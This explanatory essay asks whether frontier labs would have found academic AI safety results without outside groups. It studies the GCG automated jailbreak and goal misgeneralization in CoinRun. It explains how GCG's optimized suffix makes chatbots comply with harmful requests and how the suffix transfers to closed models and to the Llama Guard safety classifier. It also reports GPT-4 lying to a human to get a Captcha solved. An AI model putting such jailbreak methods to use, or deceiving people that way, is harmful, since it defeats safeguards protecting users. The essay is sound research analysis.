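# Would frontier labs have found academic AI safety results anyway?

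## What it means to say a result would have been found anyway

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their designers did not intend. Some of it is done at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities and independent groups also do safety research, and the labs often build on what those groups publish. But the labs employ their own safety researchers, who have direct access to the companies' models, so a lab might well have reached a given finding even if an outside group had not published it first. If it would have, the outside group's result made less difference than its reputation suggests.

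Two papers from the summer of 2023 show how the question arises. Companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether such training holds up against an adversary who searches automatically for an input that defeats it (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023). The search methods then available for text mostly failed, but the team showed that this was little evidence that the models were safe. The methods also failed in test cases the team had constructed, where brute-force search had shown that a successful input existed. The team conjectured that better methods would work and called on researchers to explore the problem. In July, Andy Zou and colleagues, a university team, published a better method, now known as GCG. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language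 Models* (2023) reported that their automated search produced text that made several companies' chatbots comply with harmful requests.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already identified the gap and had the skills to fill it, which suggests that they would soon have found a similar attack if Zou and colleagues had not. But they had also just published a paper saying that they had no such attack for text and inviting others to look for one. A lab might publish a paper like that because it is close to solving the problem, or because it has decided to leave the problem to someone else.

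### The size of the delay

The counterfactual impact of a piece of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every estimate relies on a reconstruction. Without the university team, the result might never have appeared, or a lab might already have held it privately. For a finding that matters, though, the most plausible reconstruction is usually that somebody else would have published much the same thing later. People nearly always mean this when they say that the labs "would have found it anyway", but the phrase doesn't specify how much later.

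The quantity to estimate is therefore lead time, which is how much earlier a result appeared than it would have without the work in question. If an attack like GCG would otherwise have become public in January 2024, the lead time was six months, and the work's impact came from what people did with those months. If the lead time had been six years, the result would still have been found anyway, but the work would have mattered much more.

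Lead time can differ between a lab and everyone else. If someone at Google DeepMind had a working attack in June 2023 and kept it private, the lab learned little from the July paper. Other developers and the public still learned of the weakness earlier than they would have, by however long the lab would have kept it private.

A result is overdetermined when several groups were each on course to reach it, so that losing any one of them would perhaps have delayed it slightly, but losing all of them would have prevented it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) rejected the inference that every discoverer but one is superfluous, because a discovery must be noticed as well as made to enter science. Scientists often publish findings that nobody notices until someone else finds them again, and a discovery that several teams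 announce is more likely to be noticed. On this view, a second team can have some impact even when the first has already published. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, is one way to split the credit among such teams.

### Grounds for expecting rediscovery

The historical case that a result would have been found anyway rests on multiple discovery. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines this as two or more scientists or inventors independently, and often simultaneously, arriving at a similar theory or invention. For example, Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only hours before his competitor Elisha Gray. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that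 inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor.

Merton went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. In his 1963 paper, he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators work on the same problem. Both conditions plausibly held for attacks on chatbots in 2023. Researchers in labs and universities were reading the same literature, and the two teams of that summer even tried the same earlier search method and found it inadequate.

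Lists of multiple discoveries show that they happen but not how often, because the lists leave out discoveries made by only one person. Two writers have tried to estimate the frequency, and their answers look very different. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) looked for parallel efforts behind about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found some in 105 cases, and in 72 of these more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley reports that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

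Independent discovery looks much less common in ordinary science. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several estimates of how often another team publishes the same finding while a project is under way. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a rate of about 2.5% per project. A study of structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins, found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. Clancy settles on 2–3% as plausible. If the original researcher gives up and the chance that someone else publishes the idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2–3%, the chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years is 54–67%, which implies that most papers would have had no replacement for at least that long.

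Differences in importance can reconcile the two bodies of evidence. The structural biology study also predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only information available before work on it began. The proteins with the highest predictions drew far more teams. If *p* is 10% a year, which Clancy suggests might be right for an important paper, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. He concludes that discovery has a lot of redundancy where researchers can see in advance that an idea will matter, and very little where its importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter is less worried about ideas whose importance becomes clear late, since his list includes such inventions and the rate of multiples is still high. He concedes that this is weak evidence, because he did not separate them from the rest. Lemley adds that when an invention truly had one inventor,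 it often came from an accident or an error in an experiment.

For AI safety, this suggests asking whether the labs could have anticipated the problem. A company will assign staff to a weakness that threatens its products, but it has no reason to assign anyone to a phenomenon that a researcher elsewhere discovers by chance, so the labs could have taken much longer to find it themselves.

Yearly rates from biology and physics do not apply directly to a field in which papers follow one another within weeks. If the chance of someone else publishing a given result were 10% a month, the expected wait would be ten months, and there would be a 28% chance that no one else had published it after a year. The monthly chance is hard to estimate because it depends on how many capable people were working on the problem, and it need not stay constant. Clancy notes that a missed idea may become easier to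 find as related knowledge accumulates, or harder as researchers move on to other things.

### Discoveries nobody else was near

In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 question to readers of the online forum LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that anyone who wants to have counterfactual impact should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Nobody seemed to have compiled a list of them, so he offered four tentative entries: Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on the germ theory of disease. The closest work before Shannon's that Wentworth knew of was twenty years older and had none of the core ideas.

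The replies show how hard it is to defend an entry on such a list. One reader quoted Einstein, who wrote that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905", and proposed general relativity instead, because the two people who came close to it, Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert, were arguably following Einstein's own earlier work. The same reasoning applies to labs. If a lab was near a result only because its staff had read an outside group's previous papers, its nearness does not show that it would have found the result without that group.

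Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance raise a different difficulty, which is that a result can be far ahead of its time and still have little impact if nobody takes it up. The best evidence that nobody else was close to a discovery is a long period in which nobody else made it, and decades passed before several scientists rediscovered Mendel's neglected laws. Mendel got credit for being first, but as the reader who raised the case observed, his work does not seem to have changed much, because biology learned the laws from the rediscovery.

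The same reader pointed out that Shannon and Einstein may have had close competitors who never got the chance to publish. When a field accepts a discovery at once, other people no longer have the chance to make it, so we can't see whether they would have. Testimony from peers might help, but a colleague who says that nobody else was close may just be gracious, and he cannot know what his own students would have found a year later.

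Wentworth's question assumed that a discovery someone else was about to make has little impact, which some readers also disputed. One imagined a science in which only one important discovery is possible each year, and each depends on the one before. Making this year's discovery a year early would then bring every later one forward by a year too. According to a later reply in the same thread, removing whoever was first to each important discovery from history would leave the world permanently several years behind. Both arguments hold only if later discoveries depend on earlier ones. If they don't, the benefit of being early ends when a rival would have made the same discovery.

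### Four kinds of evidence

If we know nothing else about a result, we can use general rates to estimate the chance that it would have been found anyway. For a particular AI safety result, four kinds of evidence bear on what the labs would have done: the work they already had underway, when the papers were published, who wrote them, and what the labs' own papers cite.

Parallel work is research that a lab already had underway toward the same result. Potter's study of inventions provides a useful scale for judging it. The lowest level is describing the idea, as Julius Lilienfeld did in a 1926 patent filing for a transistor-like device that nobody could have built with the materials of the time. The next is a serious attempt by a route that could have worked, and the highest is success or something close to it. A lab project counts strongly for independent discovery if it began before the outside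 result appeared and had reached the upper part of this scale, but counts against it if it began afterwards. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after he had obtained and analysed a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Carlini and colleagues are somewhere in the middle. They had tried the existing methods on text, shown that successful inputs exist, and expected better methods to find them, but they had not developed such a method.

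Publication dates help most when they are close together. If a lab and a university publish the same result within weeks, neither is likely to have learned it from the other's paper, and the lead time was probably short. If a lab independently reaches the result and publishes it three months after the university, three months is a fair estimate of how long the public would otherwise have waited. A long silence from the labs is weaker evidence than it seems that they would not have found the result. Clancy explains that once a result is public, the people capable of finding it hear about it and turn to something else. When the US patent office began to disclose applications after eighteen months instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5–15%. A lab that never published its own version may never have tried, or may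 have dropped a nearly finished project on the day it read the university's paper. Publication dates also lag behind the work by an amount that varies from team to team.

The authors' careers matter because researchers carry ideas between institutions. If the outside authors had recently left a lab, or wrote the paper with lab employees, the lab could probably have found the result itself. If they brought a skill or an interest that the labs lacked, the labs would probably have taken longer to find it without them. The line between labs and universities is often blurred. On the June 2023 paper, for example, four of the eleven authors listed only university affiliations. Research on scientists divided by war suggests that more separation would make results diverge. Clancy describes a study in which the titles of papers from the two sides of the First World War grew steadily less alike during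 the war. Labs and universities have no such barrier between them, so we should expect their results to coincide more often and be slower to call the coincidences independent.

Careers also make it less clear what the counterfactual removes. Suppose a graduate student had not received a grant for a safety project and had taken a job at a lab, where they might have done the same work. In that case, removing the grant would have changed little, but removing the student might have delayed the result by years. Anyone estimating lead time has to state whether they are removing the grant or the student.

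A lab's citations come closest to a direct statement of where its result came from. If a lab paper names an outside result as its starting point, that counts against independent discovery. If it calls the outside result concurrent and describes how the lab's own project developed, that counts in favor, particularly if the team's earlier papers lead up to the same result. Later citations by other researchers can also help identify discoveries made independently by more than one team. Clancy describes a method that treats two papers as the same discovery when other researchers repeatedly cite them side by side. It found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, but it cannot show what either team would have done without the other. Citations are also limited as evidence because lab researchers may cite a paper out of courtesy or leave out one that influenced them.

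### What the labs do not publish

All this evidence is limited to what the labs choose to release, and even their peers don't see everything. Carlini and colleagues wanted to study models that accept images as well as text, but OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 did this, so the researchers used open-source models with similar capabilities.

Structural biology has better evidence of independent discovery. Biologists usually deposit each finished protein model in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Economists could therefore see when two teams had independently completed the same work, even if one had not yet published it. Frontier labs have no equivalent archive, and outsiders have no dated record of what a lab knew in, say, June 2023.

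The missing information could move an estimate in either direction. If a lab had finished the work and kept it private, the lead time for that lab was zero. If its staff had tried several approaches and failed, the true delay was probably longer than outsiders would guess, because they can't distinguish a lab that failed from one that never tried. Merton saw the same problem throughout the history of science, where historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the problem without solving it.

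Private knowledge also does little for anyone else. Many of the discoveries of the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish remained unknown after his death, and other people had to make them again. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who first saw microorganisms, kept his lens-making methods secret, and microscopes of similar power did not become generally available until many years later. It may be enough for the safety of a lab's own models that its staff know about a weakness, but what matters for every other developer is when somebody tells them.

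Lab employees sometimes fill some of these gaps by saying what they had underway, but their recollections deserve some caution. Merton found that scientists whose biographers described them as indifferent to priority, the credit for being first, had regularly fought over it. Companies also have commercial reasons to say they already knew. A dated document or a time-stamped code repository is stronger evidence than a memory.

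An estimate of lead time should therefore be a range, and sometimes a wide one. The June 2023 paper is equally consistent with Google DeepMind having a nearly finished text attack by July and with nobody there working on one.

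## Optimization-based jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In early 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. Optimization-based jailbreaks come from an automated search instead, and GCG is the best-known example. A Google DeepMind team wrote about the same problem a month before GCG appeared, so this case offers more evidence than most cases do about what a lab already knew.

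### How well GCG worked

GCG adds a string of text to the end of a user's request. A program repeatedly changes the string, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help, because a model that begins this way usually does what the user asked. The finished string often reads like gibberish, and a single string can work on many different requests.

The search needs access to a model's internal workings, which companies don't give to outsiders. The university team therefore ran it on open models that anyone can download, mainly Vicuna, a chatbot built from Meta's LLaMA model and trained on ChatGPT's replies.

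*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* compares GCG with three older search methods, AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ. In the strictest test, the model had to produce a specific harmful statement word for word. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 88% of the statements, AutoPrompt on 25%, and GBDA and PEZ on none. In two looser tests, the model only had to make a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. One test allowed a new adversarial string for each request, and the other tried a single string on requests not used in the search.

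| Test | Model | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful statement | Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful statement | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Harmful request, new string each time | Vicuna | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful request, new string each time | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| New harmful requests, single string | Vicuna | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
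| New harmful requests, single string | Llama 2 | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

On Vicuna, GCG performed about the same as AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, on tests that didn't require exact wording. Its advantage on that model was in forcing exact wording. On Llama 2, a newer Meta model, GCG was also much better at producing one string that worked on many requests.

The team then tried its strings on the companies' chatbots, without any access to the models behind them. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. In the detailed results, the rate is 86.6% for GPT-3.5 but only 46.9% for GPT-4. The 2.1% is for Claude 2, while an older Claude model complied 47.9% of the time. All these figures count an attack as successful if any one of several strings worked. The better of two strings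 made using Vicuna alone succeeded about 34% of the time against each OpenAI model. Without a string, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

### The methods that came before

Earlier research already contained most of what GCG needed. HotFlip (2017) used a model's gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would change the output, to choose which piece of a text to replace. AutoPrompt (2020) improved on this by testing several candidate replacements before choosing one, and ARCA (March 2023) refined the approach further. GBDA (2021) and PEZ (February 2023) instead treated the choice of words as a continuous quantity, which makes the search easier but leaves the problem of converting the result back into real text.

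GCG is AutoPrompt with what the GCG team called a "seemingly minor change" to the range of replacements the search considers at each step. Its other two main elements also had precedents. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew that a chatbot was more likely to comply if they could get it to start its reply with "sure", and researchers had made single inputs that fooled a model across many cases, for images in 2017 and for text in 2019. The team wrote that all three elements had existed in very similar forms, and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable.

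The team went further in its ethics statement, describing the techniques as straightforward to implement and writing that they "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team" that wanted to generate harmful content with language models. If that is true, the labs, which employ dedicated teams, would have found the attack as well. But the team wrote this to justify publishing a working attack in full, and publication does less harm if the attack is easy to find. The team therefore had a reason to play down the originality of its work, which scientists usually have reason to exaggerate.

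They said similar things when they had less need to justify themselves. The paper's discussion section describes the method as fairly straightforward and mostly a small extension of earlier work. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk given five months after publication, co-author Kolter (2023) called the search "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradients. He said his team had thought hard about more elaborate versions, but none had worked much better.

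The GCG team's measurements are stronger evidence than its remarks that the published tools were already close to producing an alarming result. When the team gave AutoPrompt the same goal as GCG, making the model begin its reply agreeably, AutoPrompt broke Vicuna on 95% of harmful requests. Anyone who had used the 2020 method on Vicuna with that goal would already have had a working jailbreak. They would have had less success with Llama 2, and would rarely have been able to force exact wording.

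The team suggested in its paper that nobody had done this sooner because earlier researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, such as programs that judge whether a film review is positive. To fool a classifier convincingly, an attacker has to show that a person would still read the text the same way, so adding a string of gibberish proves little. But a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, so any input that gets it to do so counts as a success, however odd the input looks. The team added that language models had only recently become powerful enough for extracting such answers to be a reasonable goal.

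The dates support this explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Vicuna's developers announced their model on 30 March 2023. Outsiders therefore had an open chatbot of that quality, trained to refuse, for about four months before GCG appeared. The Center for AI Safety employed one of GCG's four original authors and supplied computing power for many of the experiments. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, it blamed Meta's open release of its models for making the attack possible. The gap of nearly three years between AutoPrompt and GCG is poor evidence that the idea was hard to have, because for most of that time there was nothing suitable to attack.

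Four months is short enough that several groups could have been working on the problem at once before any of them published. It is less clear whether one of them was at a lab.

### What the labs had underway

The labs were already red-teaming their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used one language model to write test questions for another, and Anthropic published a study in which it paid people to provoke harmful replies from its models. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that OpenAI asked outside researchers to look for ways to misuse the latest version of its chatbot before releasing it. The testers found that the system could lie about being visually impaired to get a human to solve a Captcha, and that it would suggest ways to buy illegal firearms. OpenAI added guardrails against these behaviors,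 but for months afterwards users got around the guardrails with clever prompts.

All of this work looked for inputs that a person, or a language model imitating one, might plausibly write. The GCG team observed that most of the resulting training likewise aimed to make models robust to human operators trying to trick them. Neither the red-teaming nor the training would have led a lab to search for gibberish inputs. But the red-teaming programs show that the labs cared about jailbreaks and had staff to work on them, so a lab that learned of a more powerful kind of attack would probably have pursued it.

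The June paper by Carlini and colleagues came much closer. The team tested three open models: GPT-2, which nobody had trained as a chatbot; LLaMA, which the team treated as a chat model without safety training; and Vicuna, whose developers had tried to prevent harmful output. They used two existing automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which could insert up to 30 tokens (word fragments) into an ongoing, ordinary conversation, either before or after the user's question. An attack succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

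| Model | ARCA, text before question | ARCA, text after question | GBDA, text before question | GBDA, text after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The best attack's 8% success rate in the bottom row was little evidence that safety training had protected Vicuna, though a developer might have read it that way. The attacks were weak even against GPT-2, an easier target. The team used brute force to build test cases on GPT-2, and ARCA solved only 11% of them. When ARCA could change ten times as many tokens as the brute-force solution needed, it still solved only 31%, and GBDA solved less than 10%.

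The team also attacked open models that accept images. An image is made of numbers that a search can adjust smoothly, so finding an image that makes a model misbehave is far easier than finding text that does. The attack succeeded every time on every model it was tried on. This showed that some numerical input could make these models misbehave, which was one of the team's reasons for its conjecture about text. The team offered its brute-force cases as a minimum standard for any future attack.

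### Two readings of the June paper

There is a good case that Google DeepMind was close. Its researchers had identified the gap and worked out part of the answer. They found that a model that begins its reply with something harmful will carry on without further prompting, so their attacks aimed only at the opening words. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* cites their June paper, along with a July 2023 study of handwritten jailbreaks, as a source for this idea. The published record suggests that the lab helped the university here. The June paper also thanks Erik Jones, first author of the work on ARCA, the strongest existing method, for his comments, so the team was in touch with him.

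The opposite reading rests on the team's choices. The team wrote that the end goal of such research was to improve the evaluation of defenses, not to produce better attacks. It didn't run older methods related to ARCA, on the grounds that ARCA had already outperformed them. It also tried to make the model produce particular toxic words, whereas GCG aimed to make the model agree to whatever the user had asked.

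These last two choices look like mistakes in hindsight. When the university team later gave the agreeable-opening goal to AutoPrompt, a method from the same family as ARCA, it broke Vicuna on 95% of requests. That figure can't be compared directly with the DeepMind team's 8%, partly because the university team's strings came at the end of a single request, while the DeepMind team's had to work in the middle of a longer conversation. The university team also never ran ARCA, so the two papers don't show how GCG compares with the best method the DeepMind team had tried. But part of the difference probably came from the goal each team gave its search, and a researcher can change that goal much faster than they can invent a new kind of search.

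So it would not have taken much for somebody at Google DeepMind to find a good attack. It is less certain that anybody there would have tried. A team with a nearly finished attack has some reason to hold back a paper saying that no good attack exists, because the paper invites competitors to look for one. But researchers often publish in stages, and the conjecture reads like a plan for a follow-up paper. The most natural interpretation is that nobody on the team had a result in June, but that at least some of the eleven authors meant to continue.

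### Who wrote the GCG paper

GCG came from outside the frontier labs when it first appeared. The 28 July 2023 version of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* has four authors, none of whom worked at a frontier lab: Andy Zou and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and the Bosch Center for AI, and Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety. Carnegie Mellon's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* and the *New York Times* report name the same four. The paper's website now lists six authors, including Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, who are listed first on the June paper. That list alone gives the misleading impression that a frontier lab helped discover GCG.

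Carlini and Nasr, who worked at the lab that had posed the problem, later joined the group that had solved it. This shows how close the two teams were, and it suggests that Carlini and Nasr recognized the solution as the attack they had been asking for. It also means that nobody can know what they would have published without the July paper.

Google DeepMind already had the skills that the university team brought. Fredrikson had found weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020, and Kolter said in his December talk that he had worked on adversarial attacks for quite a while. Carlini, at Google DeepMind, had the same background, and the GCG paper cites two of his 2017 papers on attacking neural networks and evading attempts to detect the attacks. Both teams applied lessons from image recognition to chatbots within months of chatbots becoming popular.

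### How the companies responded

The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Metz, who names all of these companies except Meta, reports that this happened earlier the same week. A few days' notice would have been enough to block particular strings but not to develop a defense.

The companies' public replies were vague. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, said the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that there was more work to be done. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust against adversarial attacks. A Google spokesman said Bard, its chatbot, already had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research" and that Google would keep improving them. None of the three companies claimed to have known about the attack.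 This is mild evidence that they didn't, since such a claim would have helped them commercially. The evidence is only mild because a company that admitted to knowing would have had to explain why its chatbot was still vulnerable.

Metz also quotes Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who was also a Google researcher specializing in AI security, as calling the paper "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink its guardrails. If Google had privately known of a similar attack, Jha might have been less impressed, though large companies don't tell every researcher everything.

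According to a WIRED article that Mesazona's *Defy All Defenses* (2023) reposted in August, each company introduced blocks against the exploits in the paper but had not worked out how to stop such attacks in general. Kolter sent WIRED new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said his team had thousands of them. The companies' response is consistent with their having just learned of the attack, but also with their having known about it for months without finding a remedy, since researchers had failed for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image recognition.

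Claude 2's resistance is the only hint that a lab may have been prepared. The attack succeeded against it just 2.1% of the time in the paper's first version, which was published within days of the disclosure, so the companies' blocks are unlikely to explain the low rate. The university team offered two explanations. Claude's chat interface seemed to filter the user's text before the model saw it, and Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, which would help strings made on Vicuna work against OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. Neither explanation requires Anthropic to have anticipated this kind of attack. But by December Kolter believed that something about Claude 2 made it harder to attack, and that Anthropic had since made the same change to the older Claude 1. His team could still break it with a little manual work.

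Meta's response was slower. In December 2023 it released Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. On the same day, Kolter's team ran GCG against it and produced a string that made it label anything as safe. Meta replied that it had not designed the tool to resist such attacks, which Kolter accepted. Meta had known of the weakness since July at the latest, yet more than four months later it released a safety product that was vulnerable to it. Having the result early made little visible difference to that product, so the value of the lead time depended on what the company did with it.

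### How long the labs would have taken

An estimate of whether frontier labs would have found these results anyway has to treat two findings separately. The first is a search method that reliably produces text that jailbreaks an open-weight chatbot. The second is that the same text also jailbreaks chatbots whose inner workings the attacker has never seen.

Nearly all the evidence suggests that the method had a short lead time. The tools existed, suitable models had been available for four months, and a lab had publicly identified the gap. The field was also crowded. The papers on PEZ and ARCA had appeared in February and March, as had another February paper on prompting models adversarially without access to their internals, and Carlini and colleagues followed in June. If the university team had dropped the project, those researchers would still have been working in the area, with a published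 conjecture to test.

If together they had a 15–30% chance each month of producing something equivalent, the average wait would have been three to seven months, and the chance that nobody had published after a year would have been 1–14%. These monthly chances are a judgment. Somebody who thinks the June paper ended its team's work on the problem could reasonably choose a lower one, such as 10%, which gives the ten-month wait worked out earlier. The method's lead time would be much longer than a year only under a very pessimistic estimate of how many people were interested.

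On the website of the AI security company Gray Swan, Zou, Wang and colleagues describe GCG, the attack from *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, as the first automated jailbreaking method for large language models, and say that a "gold rush" of research on attacks and defenses followed. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the earlier method AutoPrompt does nearly as well on Vicuna. If the gold rush happened, as it may well have, many capable researchers were available, but they may also have needed someone to show them that the attack was worth working on. The gold rush therefore supports both a high and a low monthly chance that someone else would have found the attack.

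The transfer to closed models looks more like an accident. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the team had already broken an open chatbot when Wang, during a discussion of the result, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. The team was surprised that it worked. Fredrikson said they had not set out to attack companies' proprietary models. In his December talk, Kolter still called the rate of transfer very surprising and said nobody knew why it happened. He guessed that the models had learned from much of the same text.

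Specialists had some reason to expect that attacks would transfer between models. Researchers had known for about a decade that an image made to fool one classifier will often fool another. In March 2023 the ARCA paper reported that about half of a set of short toxic prompts, found by searching on GPT-2, also worked on davinci-002, a closed OpenAI model. But davinci-002 predated ChatGPT, and few people would have predicted from this result that strings made on a small open chatbot would get GPT-4 to answer nearly half of a list of harmful requests.

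A surprising result can be found quickly if it is easy to check for, and checking for transfer only required copying a string into a chat window. If another university group had developed the method, someone in it would probably have tried this within days, as Wang did. If a lab had published the method with its code, readers would have done the same. In either case, the transfer result would have followed the method by a few weeks at most, so its lead time is almost the same as the method's.

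A lab might instead have developed the method and kept it private. Researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic could have run the search directly on their own model, without transferring a string from Vicuna. They might then have learned that their model could be jailbroken without learning that anyone could do it using a downloaded model, which is more urgent for a company to know. They would also have had little incentive to publish an attack on their own product or a competitor's. Carlini and colleagues were less likely to take this path, since they had worked entirely on open models and published what they found, but their employer also sold a chatbot.

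A reasonable estimate of the delay for the method is therefore three to ten months. Google DeepMind is among the labs most likely to have rediscovered it, and might have had it sooner than the public. For the transfer result, the lower end is about the same, but the upper end is perhaps a year and a half, because the first people to reach the method might have been at a lab that kept it private.

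## Goal misgeneralization

GCG worked against chatbots that the labs were selling, so the labs had a commercial reason to look for attacks like it. They had much less reason to look for goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. A team from outside the labs first demonstrated this in 2021, using a program that plays a simple video game. OpenAI had built the game and DeepMind employed several people who studied closely related failures, but neither lab had published the experiment.

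### Moving the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Software generates a practically endless supply of levels, but the coin is always at the far right. So during training, an agent (a program that chooses actions) that has learned to seek the coin behaves just like one that has learned to head right, and earns the same score.

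In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues told the two apart by moving the coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually comes to favor those that bring more reward. Their agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then played levels in which the coin could be anywhere within reach. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In the 2022 conference version, they reported that the behavior was consistent across ten training runs with different random starting points.

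The team also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%. It counted a goal failure whenever an agent missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. Failures were much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and rarer still with more. A LessWrong reader concluded from the team's chart that the 2% had cut failures to a third.

Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) measured how often. The standard agent, trained as in the original experiment, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A rule that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, and an agent retrained to seek the coin got it in 71.70%. The standard agent was therefore much closer to ignoring the coin than to pursuing it.

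Armstrong's company was promoting its own retraining method, which looks better if the standard agent does badly. The company's scores also differ considerably from those in the original chart, which used a different baseline. But in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind repeated the experiment and reached a similar conclusion. They found that the standard agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

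Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half.

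### The idea, the experiment and the name

The idea came before the experiment, and researchers usually cite the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* as its source. Evan Hubinger and his four co-authors considered models that learn to search for good plans according to an objective of their own. Training favors such a model because it performs well, but its objective may match the developers' only in the situations that training covered. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match, and outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right training objective.

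Langosco and colleagues also cite a 2016 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and illustrate the idea with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

Other people had already proposed some of the experiments that the 2021 team ran. Matthew Barnett described the game with keys and chests in 2019, and Hubinger suggested the maze in 2020. The team's members met through AI Safety Camp, which forms teams to work on safety projects. The camp and Yudkowsky's institute paid for the work.

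Koch and Langosco announced the results on LessWrong in June 2021, a month after the preprint, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of failure, and they hoped to convince the wider field of machine learning of problems that "may already seem obvious to many in this community".

The 2021 preprint called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure". The 2022 conference version used "goal misgeneralization", and the team explained in a later version that it had taken the term from a forthcoming paper by Shah and colleagues. The name therefore came from DeepMind, although the outside team was the first to publish a paper using it.

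To define goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues needed a test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all, since an agent that acts aimlessly in a new environment also earns little reward. They compared two explanations of the path an agent takes. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal. The probability of the path is then the sum, over all candidate goals, of the goal's prior probability times the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path. The second is that the agent is a device that follows a rule without aiming at anything, and the probability is a similar sum over candidate devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is, on average, larger than the second.

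Laurent Orseau of DeepMind developed this comparison with two colleagues in 2018. He is listed as an author on the later version of the paper but not on the conference version. As with GCG, a lab researcher became an author after the outside team had published its main result.

### OpenAI had the game and the agent

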